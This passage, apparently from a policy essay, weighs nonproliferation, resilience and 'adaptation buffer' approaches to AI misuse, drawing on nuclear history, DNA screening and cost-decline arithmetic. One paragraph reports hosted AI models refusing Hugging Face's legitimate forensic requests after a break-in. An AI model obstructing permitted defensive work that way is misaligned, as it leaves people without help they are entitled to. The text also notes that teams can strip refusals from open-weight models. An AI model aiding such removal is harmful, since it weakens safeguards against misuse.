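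This argument is about power between states, and it works less well for terrorism. A model that gives a novice poor advice on making a pathogen may be almost useless to an attacker, while a somewhat better one could make an attack possible. A government could adopt a fixed-capability target, trying to keep a set level of ability away from terrorists however far the best models advance. The danger at that level would be more like that of a first bomb than Horowitz and Kahn's examples suggest, though it wouldn't appear all at once. A fixed target also gets harder to defend each year, as more developers become able to train a model that reaches that level.

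### Rules for conduct

If governments can't stop the technology from spreading, they can still try to regulate how people use it. Horowitz and Kahn recommend learning from bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set standards for things that many people already have. They would update existing rules on consumer products, bank loans and weapons testing to cover AI.

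Klyman and Piliero take agreements between rivals as models. In 2015 the United States and China pledged not to steal intellectual property through hacking, although neither could stop the other from acquiring the skills. During the Cold War, the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement limited dangerous manoeuvres without limiting the ships themselves. Klyman and Piliero think a similar agreement on AI could require countries to notify one another of dangerous incidents or large training runs.

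Standards work well when people want to comply. An airline follows aviation rules because it needs permission to land. Terrorists don't apply for certification or sign pledges, so rules for conduct can affect them only through the companies and governments around them. Klyman and Piliero suggest one such rule, modeled on the Outer Space Treaty, which makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space. A similar rule for AI would give governments a reason to supervise their developers. Klyman and Piliero also want developers to assess the risks of advanced systems in secure facilities before release, much as laboratories do with dangerous pathogens.

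### What an imperfect comparison can teach

Sophia Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, thinks critics of the comparison expect the wrong thing from it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Hatz agrees that the technologies differ greatly. Those differences would matter most if a government wanted to copy a nuclear institution directly, but she finds that researchers also use the comparison in ways that don't require close similarity.

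Nuclear history is useful as a source of concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, based their plan for deterrence on the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. It also shows that governments have seriously considered radical proposals. In the 1940s, American officials proposed giving an international organisation control of fissile raw materials and a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. Some researchers cite this when they suggest international control of AI chips.

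Failures of nuclear control also offer lessons for AI. The Soviet Union rejected the American proposal, the Baruch Plan, which it saw as an attempt to preserve US nuclear dominance. In one of the studies that Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals won't consider an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead. In another, Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. He infers that AI companies with equally tight security would still leak key ideas, leaving rivals close behind.

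Hatz argues that the differences between AI and uranium can be useful. Inspectors would struggle to monitor software the way they monitor uranium, so several researchers have focused on chips. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, draws a more practical lesson from nuclear arms control, which is to prepare verification methods before politicians are ready to use them.

Some nuclear rules don't depend on scarce material. Nuclear power regulators require operators to show in advance that certain risks will stay below set thresholds, and special liability laws cover accidents. Researchers have proposed similar rules for AI developers. Horowitz and Kahn's objections to nonproliferation don't apply to these proposals.

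Hatz reviewed only works that engaged with a nuclear case and made recommendations for AI, so it isn't surprising that they contain lessons. Her review shows that the comparison can help people think about policy, but not that the resulting policies would work. It also doesn't rebut the argument about excludability, and Hatz herself repeats Sastry and colleagues' concession about released weights.

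### Why enforcement might keep expanding

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, are more concerned with the downsides of nonproliferation. They wrote *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) for the Knight Institute at Columbia University in response to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justify "extraordinary" government action.

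Kapoor and Narayanan judge how extraordinary an intervention is by whether it responds to predicted rather than demonstrated harm, whether it burdens people who aren't directly responsible, and whether it bypasses the normal democratic process. The more of these criteria it meets, the stronger its justification should be. They consider export controls on chips modest, since countries often restrict sensitive exports.

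Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect modest controls to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists. By their estimate, publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. To widen that gap, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and then hosted access to capable models. It would need a licensing system and permanent authority over what developers could release. Each advance in AI would renew the pressure for tighter rules. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of nonproliferation where the restrictions would stop, and whether, for instance, they would include limits on AI researchers moving between countries.

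Their historical examples show that governments do seek such powers but can also back down. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, a US senator introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information online. Congress eventually passed a narrower version. The government also gave up most of its restrictions on encryption software. Hendrycks and colleagues would stop short of requiring government approval for every model.

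Kapoor and Narayanan contrast AI with the nuclear regime, which they say didn't need rebuilding every few years. The regime did need revisions, such as the Additional Protocol, but the physics of plutonium stayed the same, whereas AI thresholds based on computing power would keep going out of date.

They also call nonproliferation "brittle" because it relies on a single chokepoint. If someone found a much cheaper way to train models, a country that had relied on restricting them would have little else to protect it. Hendrycks and colleagues propose three kinds of control, so the description isn't entirely fair unless an open-weight release defeats several of them at once.

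### Resilience and the state capacity it needs

Kapoor and Narayanan would put more effort into resilience, which works regardless of where an attacker got help. Their main evidence comes from computer security. When worms began to spread across the internet, companies improved browsers and operating systems, issued patches faster and paid outsiders to report flaws. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. Automated tools, many of which anyone can download, have long found software flaws on a scale that no human could match. Defenders have benefited from these tools because they know their own systems and have fuller access to them than attackers do.

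This history is encouraging, but Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful. For a time, 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites and search engines. They expect that AI could upset the balance again, and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at risk. Hendrycks and colleagues share this worry about old systems that operators can't easily patch. The two groups disagree largely about whether defenders can improve those systems before attackers get better tools.

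In biology, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker needs materials, equipment and tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain by practice and can't easily write down. They recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and having trusted experts look for gaps in these defences. Screening and tracking are forms of access control applied to physical goods. So even if AI has nothing like uranium, a weapon made with its help may still depend on something that governments can track, although gaps in DNA screening weaken that control.

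Resilience is difficult mainly because many more people have to act. A president can order a few companies to restrict their models, but protecting hospitals and power grids requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of organisations to improve their security. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that decades of procedural obstacles have "hobbled" the US government's ability to take such measures, and call its work on resilience so far underwhelming. Private companies may not make up for this. IFP's *Preparing for Launch* accepts that licensing models by the compute used to train them would be brittle, but warns that companies' incentives to prevent misuse may be far too weak given the risks to the public.

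This admission weakens the case for resilience as an alternative. Kapoor and Narayanan reject nonproliferation partly because governments couldn't enforce it, and the same objection applies to a resilience programme that governments can't carry out. Resilience does have one advantage when the work is incomplete. Securing half of a country's hospitals makes those hospitals safer, but if a government persuades only half of the developers with dangerous models to keep their weights private, terrorists can still use the other half's models.

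Progress on resilience is also hard to measure. A nuclear inspector can compare a missing quantity of plutonium with a benchmark of 8 kg, but no similar benchmark exists for how well a country could withstand an AI-assisted attack. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes assessing countries through indicators of vulnerability and resilience. That could help a government find weak points, though a good score wouldn't show that the country could stop a particular attack.

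Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) returned to the subject in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, where they announced a new research organisation called STABL. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences beyond nonproliferation and alignment (making models behave as intended). They call resilience the most neglected of these defences. Whether their forecast about availability holds depends partly on what governments choose to do about open-weight releases.

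This view still leaves room for temporary restrictions. Kapoor and colleagues say that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time. In the Knight Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limiting access to advanced models might help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare. A few months would be enough to patch some software, but replacing a power grid's old control systems could take years.

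## The view that restricting access only buys time

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, works at the same Georgetown centre as Kahn. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Toner, 2025), she agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that AI could make it much easier to attack infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that terrorists will try, and that current defences would not reliably stop them. She disagrees that governments must therefore keep dangerous models away from most people indefinitely. She thinks restrictions can delay the spread of a dangerous capability by months or a few years, and that governments should use that time to prepare for it.

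### Two kinds of target

Toner starts from two cost trends. Training the world's best model keeps getting more expensive because developers use more chips each time. But once one developer has reached a given level of ability, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly.

A policy can target either frontier models or a fixed level of capability. A frontier target covers whichever models are most advanced at the time. Few companies can afford to build those, so a regulator can track them by monitoring a small number of very large computing clusters. A fixed-capability target stays the same as the best models improve. Toner's examples are the ability to guide a beginner through an attack on the US power grid or through making smallpox at home. A policy to keep AI from terrorists has a fixed-capability target.

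A measure's usefulness can depend on its target. Toner thinks export controls could limit how many organisations can build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, but can't stop someone from stacking eight graphics processors in a basement. She also doubts that special chip features would work against terrorists, though she thinks they might help verify an agreement between the United States and China.

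To show how a fixed level of capability becomes harder to control over time, Helen Toner imagines nuclear technology improving so that a bomb needs less and less uranium and enrichment. At first, governments could still track large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to police anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. In a 2025 interview on the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, she pictured the IAEA inspecting a farmhouse with a couple of acres.

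Soil typically contains about 3 grams of uranium per tonne, so the top metre of a two-acre farm holds around 36 kg, including about 260 grams of uranium-235. That is about a hundredth of the IAEA's "significant quantity", the approximate amount that could be enough for a bomb. If the amount needed halved seven times, the farm would hold enough, assuming the farmer could extract it. The farm might then be inspected.

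Toner argues that AI differs from nuclear weapons because AI that required a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. Her comparison is between the cost of training a model and the much lower cost of running one. The laptop's owner still needs somebody else to train a compact model and publish its weights.

### How long a capability stays expensive

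Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why training costs fall. Each dollar buys more computing power as chips improve, and better algorithms need fewer operations to reach the same performance. More developers can then reach a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The same budget also buys a better model than before, which is the performance effect. The biggest spenders therefore tend to stay ahead and discover dangerous capabilities first, which gives everyone else some warning.

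A simple formula gives the length of that warning. If a capability first costs C to reach and the cost halves every h months, then after t months it costs C × (1/2)^(t/h). Setting this equal to a smaller developer's budget, B, and solving for t gives:

**months until the developer can afford it = h × log₂(C/B)**

The logarithm is the number of times the training cost must halve to fall from its initial level to the budget. The figures below are illustrative and based on an assumed cost of $100 million to train the first model with some dangerous ability.

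| Budget | Halvings needed | Wait if the cost halves every 8 months | Wait if the cost halves every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 3.3 | About 27 months | About 13 months |
| $100,000 | 10 | About 80 months | About 40 months |

Real rates vary by field. In image recognition, Pilz and colleagues cite a halving of the required computation every nine months between 2012 and 2022, while the computing power a dollar bought doubled about every two years. Together, those trends would halve the cost roughly every six and a half months.

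Raising the cost of the first model adds little delay. If it cost $200 million instead of $100 million, every wait in the table would grow by only one halving time, which is eight months or four, depending on the assumed rate of progress. Similarly, if chip controls forced a terrorist group to pay smugglers double for computing power, the group would be delayed by one more halving time. Faster progress, by contrast, shortens every wait in proportion.

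The formula accounts only for money. A small group also needs data and people who know how to train a model, so it might take longer than the table suggests. It could also take far less time if somebody gave it a finished model.

### How one release ends the wait

In the slower case in the table, a developer with $10 million reaches the dangerous capability after about 27 months. If it then publishes its model's weights, a group with $100,000 can download them that day instead of waiting until month 80. If the first developer to reach the capability publishes its weights, nobody else has to wait at all. The delay therefore depends mainly on the budget of the richest developer willing to publish, even if the terrorists have little money.

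A published model stays available for good, but not everyone can make full use of it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that running and retraining the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which limits who can misuse them directly. But a professional team could remove a model's refusals and publish the altered version, so less skilled users wouldn't have to do that themselves. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM open-weight models, jointly produced the framework.

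Even a company that publishes its weights can wait before doing so. Tse and colleagues describe how vetted security partners tested GLM-5.3 first, other users then got broader access, including through an API, and the developer released the weights only after completing the safety evaluations. They also suggest judging a release partly by how much harm society could absorb at the time. A model that is too dangerous to publish one year might then be acceptable the next because defences have improved. The length of the delay would depend on how quickly defences improve, but developers would largely make that judgement, and they may have commercial reasons to publish early.

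### What the time is for

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between when a dangerous capability is foreseen or first shown and when it becomes widely available. Governments and companies can lengthen this period by keeping the newest models private for a while, or by forecasting dangers so that they can start preparing sooner. For example, some AI companies run trials that measure how much their models help people with tasks relevant to making bioweapons. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, partly because OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of giving such help.

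A year before Toner's essay, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) set out a framework for using this time in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They distinguish "capability-modifying" measures, which change what AI can do or who can use it, from adaptation, which takes the spread of a capability as given and reduces the resulting harm. Climate policy similarly separates cutting emissions from preparing people for the warming that happens anyway.

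Adaptation can work at three points, which Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance, defence and remedy. If the threat is a terrorist cyberattack on a power grid, avoidance makes the attack harder or riskier to attempt, for instance through international agreements to track and prosecute attackers. Defence keeps an attempt from succeeding, for example by patching a flaw before anyone exploits it. Remedy limits the damage from a successful attack, for example by giving hospitals backup power and rehearsing how to restart the grid.

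Toner's own suggestions cover all three, though she stresses that she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. She would counter hacking by training infrastructure operators, building the abilities of the best models into security software before attackers have equivalents, and planning for recovery. She would counter pathogens by screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing antivirals that work on many viruses, monitoring outbreaks and stockpiling protective equipment. Much of this has little to do with AI. In the podcast, she mentioned how well the FBI detects plots before they get far.

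Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeating cycle in which people assess a risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked. The cycle can be slow. They note that governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and they worry that AI could create problems faster than institutions can respond. They therefore want adaptation to complement restrictions. Among other measures, they recommend staged release, in which a company gradually widens access to a model so that others have time to prepare.

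Toner also accepts some short-term restrictions. She approves of the current pattern, in which companies keep the most advanced models private and open equivalents follow months or years later. She is also broadly sympathetic to people who want to delay open releases of new capabilities by a year or two, or to stop China from stealing American models. But she objects to restrictions meant to last, because each fall in cost would give a government more people to watch.

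### Whether the buffer is long enough

Screening of DNA orders shows how slowly even a popular defence can advance. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) traces its progress in the United States from voluntary industry practice to government action, with support from both parties and from industry. The government issued its first binding policy for federally funded researchers on 5 November 2026, according to the news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026). Those researchers must buy from approved suppliers that check customers and screen orders. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, and the agency in charge has not received enough money to carry them out.

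According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the policy will apply only to federal grantees unless Congress extends it. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, hope that by 2030 more than 80% of companies providing synthetic DNA or the machines that make it will screen both orders and customers. By comparison, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best ones. Phasing in one partial measure could take nearly the full 12 months. This supports Toner's case for forecasting, since a government that waits for a dangerous model to appear before drafting rules will probably finish too late.

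Software companies can act faster, but they also need people to do the work. Anthropic used a model it had restricted to selected defenders under Project Glasswing to find flaws in open-source software, and by 22 May 2026 it had reported an estimated 530 serious ones to the maintainers. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* says that 75 of these had been patched by then. The share was low partly because the project was less than two months old and the maintainers had only recently heard about the flaws. But several maintainers also asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't write fixes quickly enough, so a model that was better at finding flaws would only have lengthened their queue.

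Delays in patching disclosed flaws are dangerous because attackers read the disclosures too. Aspen Digital cites data showing that attackers exploit newly disclosed flaws in less than a day on average. For flaws on a US government list of those already under attack, the median time to a complete fix has risen from 32 to 43 days. Toner expected this imbalance. She said in the podcast that a teenager can try a new model the day it comes out, while thousands of infrastructure operators have to work through old code and complicated update schedules. She regards this as a dangerous but temporary transition. That is plausible for software, because a flaw stays closed once everyone has patched it.

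Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, compare failing to use the time that restrictions buy to China's "zero Covid" policy. After its first lockdowns, China kept the virus out, and people could travel freely within the country for about two years. But its vaccines were weaker than the Western mRNA ones and too few elderly people took them, so many people died when the policy ended. Ee and Kraprayoon fear that hospitals and water utilities could be equally unprepared when restrictions on AI stop working. Such organisations often lack the staff to supervise a new security tool, even if a developer gives them access.

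Restricting access to buy time also has drawbacks. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that restricting a model delays its benefits, makes the developer's claims about it harder to check, and divides organisations into those with access and those without. Model safeguards can also obstruct defenders. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in in July 2026, hosted models blocked its requests for forensic analysis, according to Aspen Digital. The company used the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead.

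Toner concedes that her strategy might fail. She writes that she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if progress is very fast and several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and geopolitical turmoil. She also worries that someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave almost no buffer. There are signs of this. Aspen Digital describes how the security researcher Niels Provos connected commercially available models to software that managed their work, and replicated some findings of Anthropic's restricted model.

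Biology poses a harder problem, because more time may not produce an adequate defence. Toner thinks defenders with the best models will be able to counter attackers with older ones in some cases, but Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable model might not find a cure for an agent designed with a weaker one. They think governments may have to restrict the capability itself where attackers have such an advantage, and should start preparing the means to do so early. Adaptation would still be worthwhile, because protective equipment and outbreak monitoring would save lives even without a cure, but the end of the buffer would remain dangerous.

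### Delay under another name

Some people who call for nonproliferation may want little more than a delay. When Toner presses them, she often finds that they worry at least as much about AI systems escaping human control as about terrorists. They also expect progress to be so fast that restrictions would matter only briefly. She suspects that they talk about terrorism because it sounds more respectable, and thinks this makes them less credible. Onlookers think they are proposing permanent controls and argue against that.

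Toner does not apply this criticism to Hendrycks and colleagues, because she reads them as wanting to stop the spread of dangerous models indefinitely. But they too describe nonproliferation as a way to gain time to build resilience, so their position is closer to hers than that reading suggests. Kapoor and Narayanan, who argue from the opposite side, accept that short-term limits on advanced models might help.

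The three camps differ more over what a government should do if the time runs out before the defences are ready. A supporter of nonproliferation would try to extend the restrictions. Toner expects each extension to be more intrusive and less effective than the last, so she would still put the effort into adaptation. Her advice is sounder when a defence is partly in place, as when a power company is halfway through replacing its software, than when nobody has a good defence against the threat.

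## Whether knowledge or material has held weapon makers back

How much AI adds to the risk of terrorism depends partly on what would-be weapon makers have lacked. If they mainly lacked knowledge, a model that explains the work removes the main obstacle, and Hendrycks and colleagues have good reason to want such models closely guarded. If they mainly lacked material, a model's explanations change little for nuclear weapons, but the success of nuclear controls is then a poor guide to fields where the material is easy to get. Horowitz and Kahn argue something close to this. Toner's strategy also depends on the answer, because defenders have longer to prepare if terrorists still need something besides a capable model.

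### The Nth Country Experiment

In the early 1960s, American officials worried about the "Nth country", the next state to get nuclear weapons. In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons, set out to learn how far such a country could get without access to secrets. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified records, has released a redacted version of the file.

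The laboratory recruited two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to work half-time on a bomb design. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. None of them had worked on weapons before, and Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics. Selden said all he had known about explosives was that TNT was the name of one, according to the *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank 1967). James Frank, who edited the report, was a veteran weapons designer at Livermore.

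The physicists could use anything in the open literature and ask for unclassified help with computing and other technical work. They had to put every technical question to a supervising committee in writing, and the committee replied in writing so that nobody could give them a hint by facial expression. Whatever they produced became secret as soon as they wrote it down, even if every fact in it came from a library. The government later relied on the same principle when it tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb.

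The experiment is limited as evidence because the physicists had to assume that any material could be made in any shape. The laboratory wanted to leave out procurement and manufacture, so the physicists never had to obtain plutonium or machine a part.

They spent about three person-years on the design. They chose the harder of the two known types of bomb, partly because it was the more interesting problem, and finished a draft of the final report in December 1966. The "test" in April 1967 was hypothetical, but they concluded that their design was credible without a real one. They saw no way, however, to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing. Dobson and Selden then toured government agencies, presenting the work in the style of a television news programme.

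An appendix estimated what a country would need to produce such weapons. The largest expense was plutonium, which required a reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million. Running them would cost around $10 million a year, including the salaries of several hundred people. The entire design had taken three person-years of work, and a staff of 300 would do that much work in less than three working days.

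### Doubts about the design

Two Livermore physicists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, reviewed the design and were less confident in it than the young physicists who had produced it. They used computer programs that the designers didn't have, and their results disagreed with two of the predicted figures. They wrote that confidence in the expected yield, the energy the bomb would release, seemed "unwarranted". They also suspected that the designers had followed their scientific tastes where a real government might have wanted quick results.

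The Energy Department's censors removed most of this critique, along with the report's main conclusions and its list of public sources. Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy, writes of the experiment in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* that "we have no evidence that it was a success", though people often cite it as proof that bombs are easy to design. The best evidence that it succeeded is Dobson's recollection, decades later, that Frank told the pair their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Wellerstein finds this too vague to mean much and suspects the bomb would have yielded a few kilotons at most.

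He also notes that the laboratory was studying countries, so the physicists were aiming for a militarily significant yield, while a terrorist might settle for much less. When asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank suggested not, because the laboratory selected its recruits strictly and all three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

The experiment suggests that even in the 1960s, talented physicists could make substantial progress toward a plausible design using public sources, so secrecy about design was probably not the main reason nuclear weapons were scarce. But the team still had neither the material nor a working device, and nobody knows how many problems they would have met in building one.

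A similar team might work faster today. Frank thought the physicists lacked the "vital feedback process" of explaining and defending their ideas to colleagues. The physicists also complained about how long it took to word their questions and interpret the replies. A hosted AI model can answer follow-up questions within seconds, if its safeguards allow it.

### Skill that documents leave out

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that much of what weapon makers need to know is tacit knowledge, practical skill that a written design leaves out. They base this on interviews with American designers and a study of how other countries copied the first bombs. If all the experienced designers died without training successors, a later generation would have to relearn much of the work, almost as if nuclear weapons had been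 uninvented. Kapoor and Narayanan say a biological attacker also needs tacit knowledge.

Even the atomic bomb's inventors underestimated the practical work of building it. Mackenzie and Spinardi recall in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article about their research, that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff.

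In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the bomb that the United States was about to test. Soviet physicists set out to copy it, with Stalin's full backing, and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain also took longer than the United States, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. But both countries had to produce their own plutonium, which weakens these delays as evidence that tacit knowledge matters.

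Livermore's early failures are better evidence, because its designers didn't have to produce their own material. Dennis reports in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that after the laboratory opened in 1952, its staff could read everything Los Alamos had written down. Yet their first two test devices fizzled, and one failed to knock down the tower it stood on. The comparison still isn't perfect, because they were testing new designs and materials rather than copying a proven bomb.

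Dennis also cites news reports that in 1982 China gave Pakistan blueprints for a bomb and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs. He thinks this did little to speed up Pakistan's programme, because its engineers still had to learn how to build the weapon. If the reports are accurate, a lack of skill can hold back even a state that has both the design and the material. Dennis calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper, since a state with enough time and money can acquire that knowledge by trial and error.

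The need for skill may be less of a barrier to terrorists than the histories of national programmes suggest. The states running those programmes wanted reliable weapons that they could produce in numbers. MacKenzie and Spinardi caution that their research does not rule out that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude device fairly quickly.

Tacit knowledge can also become less necessary over time. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. In its early days, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Now laboratories buy a machine and train people to use it. Companies have a reason to simplify techniques in biology because thousands of laboratories will pay for them, but there is no similar market for nuclear weapons design.

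### The Khan network

From the 1980s, the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology and know-how to Iran, North Korea and Libya, using the network of foreign suppliers he had built up for Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme. Daniel Salisbury's *AQ Khan Redux?* (RUSI, 2023) describes a business that offered customers everything from enrichment equipment to a weapon design.

Libya made the least progress even though it bought the most. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), Khan first offered Libya centrifuge technology in 1984, but a Libyan official thought the work too demanding for the country. Libya later went ahead, and in 1997 it received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for another 200. It didn't test one successfully until October 2000. It then ordered 10,000 of a more advanced model, which Salisbury estimates would have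 required about a million parts. Suppliers in 13 countries were involved. Large shipments began to arrive in December 2002, but Libya never received the rotating parts, so it couldn't complete any of the new machines.

In October 2003, American and Italian authorities removed five containers of centrifuge components from the *BBC China*, a ship bound for Tripoli. Libya renounced its weapons programme two months later. It said it had never produced enriched uranium, and the IAEA found nothing to contradict this.

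Libya had also received documents on how to design and manufacture a nuclear weapon. The IAEA found no sign that anyone had worked from them and concluded that Libya lacked the ability to design or make the components. Inspectors were more worried about who else might have the information, because much of what the network sold was in electronic form. The authorities could unload centrifuge parts from a ship, but they couldn't be sure they had found every copy of a file.

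Khan's other customers did much more with what they bought. Salisbury reports that Iran received drawings and sample centrifuges in the late 1980s, then developed at least ten models of its own and enriched thousands of kilograms of material. North Korea is believed to have received about two dozen centrifuges around 2000. Ten years later, a visiting American scientist saw a plant there that appeared to be running about 2,000.

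Experts disagree about why the results differed so much. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, argues that dictators who weaken their own state institutions can't manage a weapons programme, even with extensive foreign help. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, doubts that technology is still much of a barrier, because basic centrifuges date from the 1960s and even developing countries may now be able to make them. If so, export controls explain less about which countries got the bomb than their supporters think.

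Both arguments concern states, which can spend decades building plants. A terrorist group would more likely have to steal finished material. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, held workshops with nuclear security experts. Its *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) draws on those workshops and identifies access to high-quality nuclear material, rather than hazardous knowledge, as the main bottleneck for a malicious actor. That fits the historical record, since no terrorist group is known to have obtained such material. A group that did would still need considerable skill to make a weapon.

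### What stays scarce in each field

Other weapons depend much less on a material that governments can guard. The table compares four fields, assuming that the necessary information is already public.

| Field | What remains scarce | Where governments can intervene | Skill still needed | Likely value of model safeguards against terrorists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Fissile material | Production plants, stores and transport | High | Low, unless a model helps with theft or sabotage |
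| Chemical | Some precursors, many with ordinary industrial uses | Sales and stocks of listed chemicals | Considerable | Moderate |
| Biological | Little, since pathogens replicate and companies make DNA to order | DNA orders and laboratory supplies | High, but better equipment may reduce it | High |
| Cyber | Almost nothing beyond a computer and an unpatched flaw | The systems that attackers target | Falling as models do more of the work | High |

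Chemical weapons come closest to the nuclear case because an attacker uses up physical ingredients and generally needs more of them to harm more people. Governments can watch for unusual purchases. But many precursors have legitimate buyers, so trying to buy them is weaker evidence of a customer's intentions than trying to buy plutonium.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments overrate tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His case shows that a determined attacker can sometimes acquire the skill, but not how often such attempts succeed, since people who fail early rarely attract attention.

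Governments have less material to guard in biology than in the nuclear field. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) lists several trends that have made materials less of a bottleneck, including cheaper DNA synthesis, standardised kits and easier access to laboratory equipment. Anthropic cites this and the possibility that a virus could spread far beyond its first victims as reasons to prioritise biological risks.

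Screening orders for synthetic DNA is the nearest biological equivalent to guarding fissile material. Before making the DNA, a company can compare the order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is and why they want it. This works regardless of how the customer learned what to order, so it can stop someone who used an open-weight model with no safeguards.

Screening DNA orders is much weaker than nuclear controls after the sale. IAEA inspectors can return to a plant and compare its stock with its records, but a sample that grows can't be tracked by weight. Someone could take a small amount, grow more and leave the original stock looking unchanged. Pathogens also have no equivalent of the 8 kg benchmark for plutonium, because a tiny quantity could be enough to start with. The supplier's decision to fill or refuse an order therefore has to provide much of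 the protection that repeated inspections provide for plutonium. If a company doesn't screen an order, nobody can make up for that later. Screening also doesn't help against someone who already has a pathogen.

Cyberattacks require the least material. An attacker needs a computer, a connection and a flaw in the target's software. Only the flaw is scarce, and defenders can remove it for good by patching, whereas governments must guard plutonium for as long as it exists.

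### Why safeguards matter less where material is scarce

A simplified calculation shows how the value of model safeguards depends on the availability of material. Suppose that an attack requires information, skill and material, and that a group's chances of obtaining each are independent. Then:

**chance of success = chance of getting the information × chance of having the skill × chance of getting the material**

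Suppose that model safeguards reduce a group's chance of getting the information from 50% to 25%, and that the group has a 20% chance of having the skill. If tight controls give it a 0.1% chance of getting the material, the safeguards prevent about one success in every 20,000 attempts. If it has a 90% chance of getting the material, they prevent about one in every 22. The same safeguards therefore prevent 900 times as many attacks when the material is easy to get.

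These figures are only illustrative, and the calculation leaves out how much harm an attack would do. A nuclear explosion could be so destructive that even a small reduction in its probability is worthwhile. The assumption of independence could also be wrong, because a group that uses a model to learn how a weapon works might also use it to help obtain the material.

The Frontier Model Forum's experts were concerned that AI could piece together public information about a nuclear site, help plan an attack on it or write convincing messages to deceive its staff. A facility's security depends partly on keeping outsiders from learning how it works, but the nuclear industry published much of its information when people had to request and read each document individually. A filter for questions about bomb physics could miss these uses, since the same techniques would work against many other kinds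 of infrastructure.

### The nuclear-query classifier

Anthropic built a filter of this kind with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. The filter is a useful test of the claim that safeguards matter least in the nuclear field, because it would be odd for a company and a weapons agency to spend more than a year on a safeguard that added almost nothing.

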